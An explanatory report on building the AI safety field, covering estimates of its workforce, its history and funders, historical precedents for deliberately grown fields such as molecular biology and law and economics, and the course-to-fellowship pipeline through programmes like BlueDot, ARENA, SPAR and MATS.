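# Field-building strategy for AI safety and its critics

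## What is field-building in AI safety, and how large is the field?

Field-building in AI safety is work to increase the number, skill and connections of the people who try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Field-builders run courses, fellowships, student groups, workshops and conferences, approach established researchers, and help people into policy jobs. Some funders call this work capacity-building. The best-known estimate is that the field employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Both figures depend heavily on who counts as working on AI safety.

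### The terms

AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. For example, before a company releases a new model, researchers might test whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Direct work means doing the research, policy or engineering oneself. The scientist who designs that test and the civil servant who drafts a rule requiring it both do direct work. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. An example is developing a training method that lets a model write longer programs without mistakes.

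Field-building enables other people to do AI safety research, rather than producing that research directly. For example, in 2021 some Stanford students started a part-time project to pair newcomers with experienced safety researchers. It grew into MATS, now one of the largest fellowships in the field.

The boundaries of field-building are unclear. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts curriculum writing, event planning, managing researchers, grantmaking and even podcasts as field-building. Direct work can also build the field as a side effect, since a professor who spends most of the week on research may still train dozens of students.

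The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics is more troublesome. AI ethics deals with discrimination, privacy, labour and other harms from systems already in use, and the two communities seldom write papers together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one community or the other, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them.

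Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on how "AI safety" is defined. Researchers at Georgetown University used a broad definition that included topics such as bias, and found about 30,000 safety papers over five years, or about 2% of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which separates safety from ethics and covers only selected conferences, counts 34 safety papers in all of 2020. Some of that gap comes from the databases used, but much of it comes from the definitions. Field-builders and their funders nearly always use the narrow definition.

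### A short history

In the 2000s, a handful of people worked in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, worked on the theory of machines more intelligent than their makers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

Two movements grew up around these people and supplied most of the early recruits. Effective altruism took shape in Oxford around the end of that decade. Its members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how money and careers can do the most good, and they have put both into global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who want to reason better. It has a strong interest in probability and errors in human judgement. The two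 movements share some members and a concern about advanced AI. Since about 2023, newcomers have more often come to AI safety without going through either movement.

Academics began to enter the field around 2015, the year of a meeting in Puerto Rico on the long-term risks of AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2016. 80,000 Hours estimates that still only a few dozen people worked in the field full time in 2017.

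The field expanded in 2021 and 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists about 70 technical organisations and research groups, a third of which date from those two years. Those founded then include MATS, the non-profits Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and Anthropic, which now trains some of the most capable AI models. Money seemed plentiful until the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major donor.

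OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and in 2023 AI safety reached the general public. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models. Campaign groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI appeared. Of the field's two oldest institutions, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and MIRI turned from technical research to advocacy.

By late 2026 AI safety had become a national political dispute in the United States. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies then called for slower development. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes opposition from "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and from an overlapping "tech right",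 which treats regulation as a gift to China. Prominent investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation.

### Counting the people

Most statements about the size of the field are based on McAleese's estimates. He listed every organisation he could find and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each from staff pages, LinkedIn and the organisation's publications. He describes the final number for each as an intuitive guess. In 2022 he estimated that there were about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in everything else, mainly policy and governance. In 2025 he estimated that there were about 600 technical FTEs, at 67 active organisations, and about 500 non-technical ones.

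McAleese also fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025. They give annual growth of 24% in technical organisations and 21% in technical FTEs, and about 30% for both non-technical organisations and FTEs. These rates are less reliable than his totals. The model uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, so it includes Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010. A reader who remembered 2015 would have guessed that at most 30 people worked in the field then, compared with roughly 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. Overcounting staff in the early years lowers the estimated growth rate, so the true rate for technical FTEs was probably above 21%. His technical totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year.

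The non-technical figures have different weaknesses. The 30% growth rate comes from a straight-line fit, but a straight line doesn't grow at a constant percentage rate. The fivefold increase since 2022 is also partly due to generous counting. The total includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, though one staff member estimated that perhaps a quarter of them work on the risks of very advanced AI. It also includes 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work largely on present-day harms.

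The undercounts are probably larger than the overcounts, and they concern frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) and universities. For the labs, McAleese worked from published research and counted only teams that do safety full time. He concedes that many other employees may work on it part of the time. For universities, he listed research groups known for safety, which leaves out professors who study the same problems under another name. His estimates for known groups can also be too low. He counts 10 full-time equivalents at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there puts the number at 18. Another reader noticed that McAleese's second count gave higher estimates for past years than his first, and reasoned that if the pattern continued, the true figure for 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate. McAleese replied that a longer list and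 a change in his model explained some of the rise.

Conference papers support the suspicion of an undercount. *Whose Safety?* counts 1,282 safety papers in 2025, up from those 34 in 2020. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, which put safety ahead of ethics for the first time. The number of papers grew 38-fold, while the organisations McAleese counted grew far more slowly. Many of the authors evidently work outside those organisations. Of 954 safety papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, only about 150 have a traceable tie to a known safety organisation or funder. The search will have missed some ties, and writing one safety paper does not make someone a full-time safety researcher, but the gap is very wide.

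No full count for 2026 seems to exist. The closest is a count covering only the labs, in Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. When the labs declined to give her figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news reports. The firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese's lists have 105 full-time equivalents at the first three and no figure for xAI.

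The two searches counted different things. Glass.ai included outsiders who report bugs for a reward, fellows on temporary contracts, and staff who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, and again gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 for its own staff materially understated the number. Outsiders cannot check this, and even access to the payroll would not settle it entirely, because definitions differ on whether to count an engineer who trains a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to please customers.

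Broader definitions give larger totals. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI. Exame's *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026) reports LinkedIn data showing that AI safety vacancies rose 91% in a year, but those include jobs such as checking whether a company's chatbot leaks confidential information, which few field-builders would count as AI safety. A reasonable estimate for 2025 is about 1,100 people at dedicated organisations, and the total including labs and universities could well be two or three times that.

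Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that about 2,000 people will train in AI safety research fellowships during 2026, and only about 300 in other kinds of fellowships. The research fellows alone would be more than three times the technical workforce that McAleese counted a year earlier, though fellowships last months and not every fellow stays in the field. The AI industry as a whole is growing faster than the safety field in both staff and money, according to 80,000 Hours.

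### Who pays, and who runs the work

Labs and governments pay the safety staff they employ. The courses, fellowships and student groups that lead to such jobs depend far more on philanthropy, and there one funder dominates. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Its capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's grantmakers on AI risk, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Not all of that was for AI safety in the strict sense, because the team's remit is global catastrophic risk in general, but AI now takes up most of its attention. These are its main grantees:

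| Grantee | What it does |
|---|---|
| MATS | Runs a research fellowship that places participants with experienced mentors |
| BlueDot Impact | Teaches online courses on AI safety and helps students find jobs |
| Constellation | Runs a research centre and shared offices in Berkeley, with fellowships and workshops |
| LISA | Runs shared offices and event space in London for safety researchers |
| 80,000 Hours | Gives career advice, keeps a job board and makes podcasts and videos |
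| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) | Organises the movement's conferences and supports its local groups |
| Tarbell | Trains journalists to cover AI and pays a stipend while they work in newsrooms |
| FAR.AI | Does safety research and holds workshops for researchers; the grants in question support its events |
| University groups | Introduce students to AI safety through reading groups and retreats; Harvard's is among the best known |

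Smaller funders include Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which has paid individuals to try safety research. Roughly 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants for a living. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that donations would surge if Anthropic went public, which could shift the balance among funders.

A small group of people fund, run and recommend field-building. 80,000 Hours calls field-building one of the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. 80,000 Hours also receives money from Coefficient Giving, and Asya Bergal, a grantmaker there, commented on drafts of its guide. The advice may be sound, but much of the published argument for field-building comes from people who do it or pay for it.

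Critics of field-building, some of them within AI safety, raise four objections. Fast growth may lower the quality of the work if newcomers arrive faster than experienced people can select and teach them. Recruits may end up in capabilities research and speed up the technology they were worried about. Some recruiting may be unfair to recruits, especially when it presses students towards a large decision before they have heard the case against it. Finally, field-builders might do more good by doing the research themselves.

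## What do fields that were built on purpose in the past show?

Funders had tried to grow other fields before AI safety, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, looked for precedents early. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2017) described eight fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. Six grew: bioethics, geriatrics and environmentalism in the United States, animal advocacy, neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement. The other two, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, hardly grew. Muehlhauser found candidates in earlier research on philanthropy, an almanac of American giving and his colleagues' suggestions. He mostly chose fields that had good written histories and resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016.

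He concluded that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often worked. He listed workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals for academic fields, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for advocacy movements. AI safety funders now pay for nearly all of these. He also found that fields differed hugely in who paid, how actively the funders steered, and how much of the growth came from outside events. He studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. He planned to spend under ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he warned that his accounts of the other seven fields were more likely to be wrong.

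### Molecular biology

Molecular biology is a clear case of a funder setting out to change a science, though it is not among the eight. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, became head of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932. He had roughly $2 million a year to spend, a large share of all US research money at the time, according to *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987). The Rockefeller boards had previously given most of their science money to a few strong institutions for buildings and endowment. Weaver persuaded the trustees to choose a field first and then people within it. He chose biology because he thought physics and chemistry had developed tools that could answer its open questions.

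Weaver relied mainly on project grants. According to the historian Robert Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), these came to about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, and typically paid physical scientists and biologists to work on a problem together. Under these grants, Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University used heavy water in biological experiments, and Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh applied radioactive isotopes to physiology. The Svedberg, a Swedish chemist, developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins large molecules fast enough to separate them. Weaver had selected 39 projects by the end of 1934. According to a history by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he and his staff looked for researchers whose work crossed disciplines and talked them into taking up biology, rather than waiting for applications.

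Weaver's programme had given out about $90 million by the time he retired in 1959. The usual evidence for its success is a count by the geneticist George Beadle. He identified 18 Nobel laureates from 1954 to 1965 whose work touched on molecular biology, and found that 15 had received Rockefeller support, on average more than 19 years before the prize. The long gap suggests that Weaver recognised talent before others did. The count is weaker evidence that his grants helped the laureates succeed, since a funder with good judgement would pick future laureates even if the money changed nothing, and it leaves out grantees who achieved little. Beadle had himself received Rockefeller money. Max Delbrück, a physicist who moved into biology, gave more direct testimony. In a 1967 letter that Rees quotes, he told Weaver that he would hardly have been able to make his contributions without the Foundation's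 support.

Weaver also benefited from a trend that was already under way. Kohler points out that geneticists and embryologists were already calling for more chemistry in their subjects, and several physicists expected great discoveries in biology. The plan that succeeded was also very different from the one Weaver first persuaded the trustees to support. In 1934 he promised them a "new science of Man" that would cover hormones, sex, psychology and even the breeding of superior people. By 1937 the Foundation had moved hormones and sex research to its medical division, and Weaver turned towards biochemistry. The name "molecular biology" dates from 1938.

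The programme had critics inside the Rockefeller organisations. Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, argued in 1934 that a central plan would tempt scientists to choose subjects for the sake of the grants. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to direct research in biology. Henry Dakin, a chemist, wanted less planning and more opportunism. The trustees kept the programme and told the officers to choose projects more strictly.

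### Law and economics

Law and economics is the study of how legal rules affect incentives. A scholar might ask whether making manufacturers pay for injuries leads them to build safer products. The subject took shape at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Muehlhauser relies here on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, who gives much of the credit for the field's spread to one organiser, the law professor Henry Manne. Manne taught economics to law professors in seminars lasting several weeks. He founded the first law-school centre for the subject, ran a course for federal judges, and raised money for fellowships that put economics students through law school. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts.

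The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative funder, learned of law and economics through Manne and began funding programmes in it at leading law schools in the early 1980s. The foundation relied on rivalry among the schools, since others felt they had to follow once Chicago, Yale and Harvard taught the subject. Eight more schools opened Olin-funded programmes or centres between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to the subject from 1985 to 1989, a small sum for a change on that scale.

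The money achieved a lot partly because the field still had so much easy work to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled winning tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy scholars that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Young academics who joined could expect to publish something important quickly. Teles adds that professors and judges came to Manne's seminars because they found them stimulating. The networks that later helped conservatives find allies and fill government posts formed as a by-product.

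Manne's course for judges has produced the best evidence in any of these cases, because its effects show up in court records. Almost half of federal judges took the course between 1976 and 1999. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) compared each judge's decisions before and after attendance, using all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and one million sentencing decisions from the trial courts. This comparison removes any lasting difference between judges who attended and those who didn't, but it would still mislead if judges signed up just as their views were changing for other reasons. In the working paper, Ash and colleagues give reasons to think this is unlikely: judges of all backgrounds wanted to attend, applicants regularly outnumbered places, and the organisers admitted them in order of application.

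After the course, judges used more economic language and decided economic cases in a more conservative direction. They ruled against regulators more often, favoured weaker antitrust enforcement, and imposed more and longer criminal sentences. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by The Intercept (2018), the economists describe a "sharp and sudden" rise in votes against federal labour and environmental agencies. The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. In an early draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) estimated that once a Supreme Court ruling had given judges more discretion, attendees gave sentences 20%, or ten months, longer. They also found that judges who sat with attendees picked up the economic language.

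The course that led to all this lasted two to three weeks, according to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*. Manne maintained that it had no direct effect on how judges decided cases. The study is strong evidence that brief teaching can change how powerful people use their power. It is much weaker evidence about turning students into researchers, which most AI safety programmes try to do, because the judges already had their jobs and only needed to think differently in them.

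### Bioethics and geriatrics

American doctors traditionally settled the ethical questions of their profession themselves. From the 1960s on, new treatments such as heart transplants raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend their time on. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions and began to call themselves bioethicists. The Rockefeller Foundation and other donors paid for the first major institute, the Hastings Center. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

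When government commissions and courts needed experts and medical schools needed textbooks, the institutes could supply them. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and instructors often taught from a textbook by early staff of the Kennedy Institute. Muehlhauser estimates total funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s at $10–20 million. He thinks, but is not sure, that the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, and he says the funders "got lucky" in how much their early efforts changed.

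American bioethicists succeeded because the American Medical Association had, luckily for them, given up authority over medical ethics, and they were ready to take it over. Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, notes that European doctors faced the same new technologies but their professional bodies kept that authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision.

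Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, grew more slowly and at greater expense. The John A. Hartford Foundation began supporting the field in the early 1980s, when it already had journals and textbooks but was small compared with the ageing population it would have to serve. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants, worth $451 million, for training, research, new centres and teaching materials. The foundation and its grantees also got questions about geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach it. Muehlhauser found that many of the grants worked well and some were disappointing. He has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without Hartford, but he could not judge whether the money was well spent.

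### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by the mid-2010s companies had preserved only about 250 people. From the mid-1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler promoted molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building objects atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers. The US government later funded nanotechnology on a large scale, but the money went mainly to more feasible chemistry and materials science, and officials largely excluded Drexler.

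Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of both ideas had made the same two mistakes. They wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the scientists closest to them, who would have been the new fields' most natural recruits. Cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue, and chemists resented the publicity the ideas got with so little science behind them. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity was bringing in large sums of money.

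The cryobiologists retaliated. According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, they called cryonicists frauds until they were threatened with a lawsuit, changed the bylaws of professional societies to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. They also urged the California board that oversees funeral directors to investigate cryonics and shut it down. Muehlhauser points out that Darwin was a party to the quarrel.

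A simpler explanation for both failures is that the ideas may not work. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built an assembler, and scientists may have stayed away for that reason alone. Muehlhauser accepts that this could account for all of the slow growth, and is very uncertain whether the hostility made any difference. Even if neither idea works, the quarrels are a warning for AI safety, because its early advocates also came mostly from outside the neighbouring science and it needs recruits from machine learning.

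### What it costs to redirect a scientist

Established scientists are hard to draw into new topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured this with data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. The NIH sometimes invites applications on a topic it has chosen. The paper estimated how a scientist's decision to apply depended on the money available and on how closely the topic resembled the scientist's earlier work. Both mattered, but similarity mattered much more, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper.

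According to an abstract of Myers's draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's direction by one standard deviation. Myers calls this a qualitatively small change. In the abstract of the published paper, Myers says only that a small change takes a substantial amount of funding, so the $1 million figure is best read as a rough indication. If Myers is right, funders have to pay a great deal to draw scientists away from their own interests, which Flexner had worried grants would do too easily.

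Targeted grants may be worth their extra expense, because Myers also found that they drew more productive scientists. But funders may be paying for the wrong thing. In a later article, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers writes that he knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories, because funders expect research and papers in return. Weaver's project grants were one way to lower the cost of redirecting research, since a physicist could apply a technique to a biologist's problem without first becoming a biologist.

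Myers's estimate applies to scientists with laboratories, staff and a reputation in one subject. A student has much less to give up, which is a reason to recruit people before they specialise, as most AI safety programmes do. But recruiting this way leaves the field short of senior people who can teach newcomers.

### How far the comparison holds

Muehlhauser could study only fields that someone had written about, and historians rarely write about fields that disappeared after a few workshops and fellowships. Cryonics and nanotechnology are failures that became famous, but nobody has counted the obscure ones. A funder therefore cannot use his conclusion that the obvious methods "often work" to estimate how often they work, or how a new field's chances of success compare with those of a field that nobody funds.

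Outside events also contributed much to several of the successes. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who told Gallup that the government should give more attention to air and water pollution rose from 17% to 53%, and no funder had planned it. Neoliberals, who wanted freer markets and smaller government, founded their main society in 1947 and waited until the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together and discredited the economic policies they opposed. Their preparation still mattered because they had economists and detailed proposals ready when politicians looked for alternatives. The release of ChatGPT brought AI safety a similar surge of attention, and on this reading the earlier field-building was useful because it had people ready for it.

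Preparation of that kind takes time. Weaver's laureates won their prizes about two decades after their first grants, neoliberals waited more than thirty years for power, and Hartford spent three decades on geriatrics. Programmes that slow will not help much if AI systems that could cause a catastrophe arrive within a few years. The faster cases are more encouraging. Bioethics became a standard part of medical training in little more than a decade, and Manne's judges changed their rulings soon after a short course. In both cases, the field-builders reached institutions that already had authority, so they did not have to wait for a new generation to gain influence.

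AI safety differs most from these earlier fields in who else wants its recruits. No large industry was hiring geriatricians to work against the aims of geriatrics. When government and companies began to fund molecular biology on a larger scale in the 1950s, they extended Weaver's work, and corporations had their own reasons to like neoliberal ideas. The environmental movement grew despite business opposition, with most of its support coming from members and small donors, but companies could pollute without hiring environmentalists. Many of the skills used in AI safety, by contrast, can also help frontier labs make AI systems more powerful, and the labs pay well for them.

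The nearest parallel is the early conservative law firms that Teles describes. Their founders meant them to defend free markets in court, but the firms depended on local businesses, which dropped free-market principles whenever government intervention favoured them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report on these failings for the Scaife Foundation, a conservative funder. The report led many donors to move their money to new organisations that relied less on business, and these later won important Supreme Court cases. AI safety funders can likewise support independent groups, but some safety research needs access to models that only the labs have.

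## How does a newcomer become a working safety researcher?

A newcomer to AI safety research usually starts with some reading and a free online course, then moves on to technical training, a part-time research project with a mentor, a full-time fellowship and, with luck, a job. Field-builders call these stages the pipeline, or the funnel when they are thinking about the people who drop out. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, an April 2026 forum post by Topaz, agucova and Bates, lists the usual steps for a researcher as BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, MATS, a junior position and then a senior one. Many people skip steps or take them out of order. Of the 26 people who finished the ARENA course in June 2026, eight had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

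### Courses and first projects

Student groups often provide a newcomer's first reading. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), for example, is an eight-week reading group with no homework. It covers how machine learning works, how a system can pursue a goal its designers did not intend, and what governments might do about it.

BlueDot Impact's courses began as AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* introduced the BlueDot name for a round in early 2023, which had eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project. The courses are now shorter. Most people start with the 25-hour *AGI Strategy*, and those with a technical background can go on to the 30-hour *Technical AI Safety*. For each unit, participants read and write for two or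 three hours, then spend two hours on Zoom with about eight others and an expert. Staff look out for promising people during the course and introduce them to employers and fellowships. BlueDot Impact also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field.

Someone who has finished such a course knows the main ideas but may never have run an experiment on a model. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches people how to do this in London over four or five weeks. Participants work in pairs on programming exercises in which they build a small language model, look for the parts of a model responsible for a given behaviour, train a system by rewarding it, and write tests of what a model can do. They spend the last week on their own project.

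The skills are equally useful for capabilities research, so ARENA selects for how likely applicants are to work on safety as well as for technical ability. It received 571 applications for the round that began in May 2026, and 27 people started. They estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken them almost ten weeks. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation, more than the speed. That seems plausible, because anyone can study the exercises online. ML4Good (2026) runs shorter camps of about nine days for some 20 people.

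SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, gives many people their first research experience. Kairos runs it remotely and part-time. Mentors post projects, and applicants can apply to as many as they like without prior research experience. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Of applicants to one or two projects, 13% found a place, compared with 33% of applicants to six to ten. Applying widely probably helps, though those who do may also be keener or better prepared. SPAR looks for mentors with about the experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so someone who has recently finished a fellowship can supervise beginners.

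### Fellowships and jobs

A full-time fellowship gives a newcomer months of research under an experienced mentor. In each round, MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, many of whom work at frontier labs. It moved from two rounds a year to three in autumn 2026. Each fellow also has a research manager, who helps keep the project on course. According to MATS, roughly three-quarters of fellows stay for a further 6 to 12 months. Constellation's Astra fellowship in Berkeley is similar. In London, Pivotal takes about 25 people for nine weeks, and LASR Labs runs for 13 weeks with an £11,000 stipend.

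The labs have started fellowships too. Anthropic planned its first for March 2025, originally for six months. In *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, Rumage (2026) reports that applicants need no publications or experience in machine learning, and that the projects now cover security and machine learning as well as safety. The pay is about three times the stipend in MATS's summer round, though MATS also provides housing and meals. Over 40% of the first cohort later joined Anthropic full-time, so the programme also gives Anthropic a way to assess potential employees.

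OpenAI's pilot fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI announced it hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. If so, they miss one of the main advantages of working at a lab.

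These were the terms of the main programmes in 2026:

| Programme | Length | Pay and costs | Size and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, technical course | 30 hours over six days or six weeks, online | Free | Groups of about eight; applicants need to know the basics of how language models learn |
| ARENA | Four or five weeks, London | No stipend; travel, housing and food covered | About 30 places; form, coding test and interview |
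| SPAR | Three months at 5–20 hours a week, remote | Volunteer programme | Over 130 projects in spring; each mentor chooses |
| MATS, autumn round | Ten weeks, mainly Berkeley and London | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | About 120 fellows in a typical round; central review, then mentors choose |
| Anthropic | Four months, in the US, UK or Canada | $3,850 a week | References, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion |

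The last stage is getting hired. According to 80,000 Hours, some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and they tend to get several offers. A fellowship helps partly by making a newcomer easier to judge. In a voluntary MATS survey of former fellows, 32 said the programme had improved their skills and 30 said it had strengthened their CV.

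### How MATS chose 126 people from 2,203

MATS's unsigned *How many applicants made it to each stage?* documents the fellowship's summer 2026 round in unusual detail, evidently from internal records. Applicants first described their background and chose the kinds of research that interested them. A language model then screened out about one in ten applicants, those who were clearly below the minimum standard.

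A language model then scored the remaining 1,991 applicants against written criteria. By far the most popular choice was empirical research, which means running experiments on AI models. For that track, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. The formula cut the research mark by 40% if an applicant's experience was in a distant subject.

At the last stage, 804 people applied to particular mentors. (The analysis also gives a cut-off of about 600, which probably refers only to the empirical track, where 638 got through.) Mentors invited 519 of them to an interview or a test task and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants to the program, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

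Mentors therefore have most of the influence at the end, and MATS has to trust them. MATS chooses expert advisers, who choose the mentors, who choose the fellows. It calls this a "chain of trust" and adopted it because its staff cannot be experts in every branch of the field.

### The arithmetic of the pipeline

The simplest model of a pipeline multiplies the number of people who enter by the share who pass each stage:

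people at the end = entrants × c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Each c is a conversion rate. For the MATS round, 2,203 × 0.904 × 0.404 × 0.235 × 0.667 gives 126 offers. Doubling the number of applicants would not double the number of fellows, because the conversion rates would fall. About 100 mentors can supervise only so many people.

A bottleneck model allows for this by giving each stage a capacity:

Fᵢ = min(qᵢ × Fᵢ₋₁, Kᵢ)

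Here Fᵢ is the number of people who get through stage i, qᵢ is the share of those from the previous stage who are qualified and want to continue, and Kᵢ is the number of places at stage i. Fᵢ is the number of qualified people who want to continue or the number of places, whichever is smaller.

Suppose that 1,000 beginners take a course and 200 of them become good enough for a fellowship. Fifty mentors take two fellows each, so there are 100 places. (Filan's *MATS mentor selection* reports that the typical fellow in an earlier MATS round shared a mentor with one other fellow.) Sixty of the 100 fellows become employable, and employers have 80 openings, so the pipeline produces 60 researchers.

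If the number of beginners doubles to 2,000, there are 400 qualified applicants, but still only 100 places and 60 new researchers. The mentors turn away 300 qualified people instead of 100. Ten extra mentors would do more, since 120 fellows would yield 72 researchers. With 25 extra mentors, 150 fellows would yield 90 candidates for 80 openings, and the shortage would be of jobs instead of mentors.

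Extra beginners do help in one way in this example, because mentors can take the best quarter of the qualified applicants instead of the best half. The gain depends on how well an application predicts research ability. In a companion analysis, MATS (2026) found that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive rounds. If predictions are that accurate and ability follows a bell curve, choosing from twice as many people would raise the average fellow's ability by only about 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations. The true gain could be larger, because mentors rated only the people who got in, and any predictor looks worse when the range of ability is narrow. It could also be smaller if the extra beginners were weaker than the first thousand.

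80,000 Hours argues that talent is heavy-tailed, meaning the best people achieve far more than the rest. If so, finding one exceptional researcher among the extra thousand could justify the cost of teaching them all. The bottleneck model explains why more beginners may not produce more researchers, but it largely leaves out these rare individuals.

The model also has a fixed number of mentors, although fellows can later become mentors themselves. SPAR says it offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025 and more than 130 the following spring, without lowering its standard for mentors. Extra places for fellows can therefore ease the mentor shortage later, as long as former fellows stay in the field and agree to mentor.

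### Which people are scarce?

There is good evidence that mentors are scarce. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list whom mentors had thought good enough to rank, half as many as received offers. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places. Programmes try to make better use of their mentors by giving them help. According to MATS, the median mentor in its winter 2023–24 round reported getting 10% more done because of research managers.

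Topaz and colleagues argue that AI safety's most serious shortage is now of generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff, field-builders and founders. Their case rests partly on an estimate from Kairos and Constellation of about 300 non-research fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows. The 300 include journalists, policy staff, entrepreneurs and student organisers, and Topaz and colleagues think the non-research programmes lead to only 5 to 10 field-building hires a year.

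Those totals are rough because they rely partly on projections from data that end in late 2024. They also count part-time programmes such as SPAR alongside full-time ones, so someone who does SPAR in spring and MATS in summer may be counted twice. Even so, the gap between research and everything else is too large for double counting to explain.

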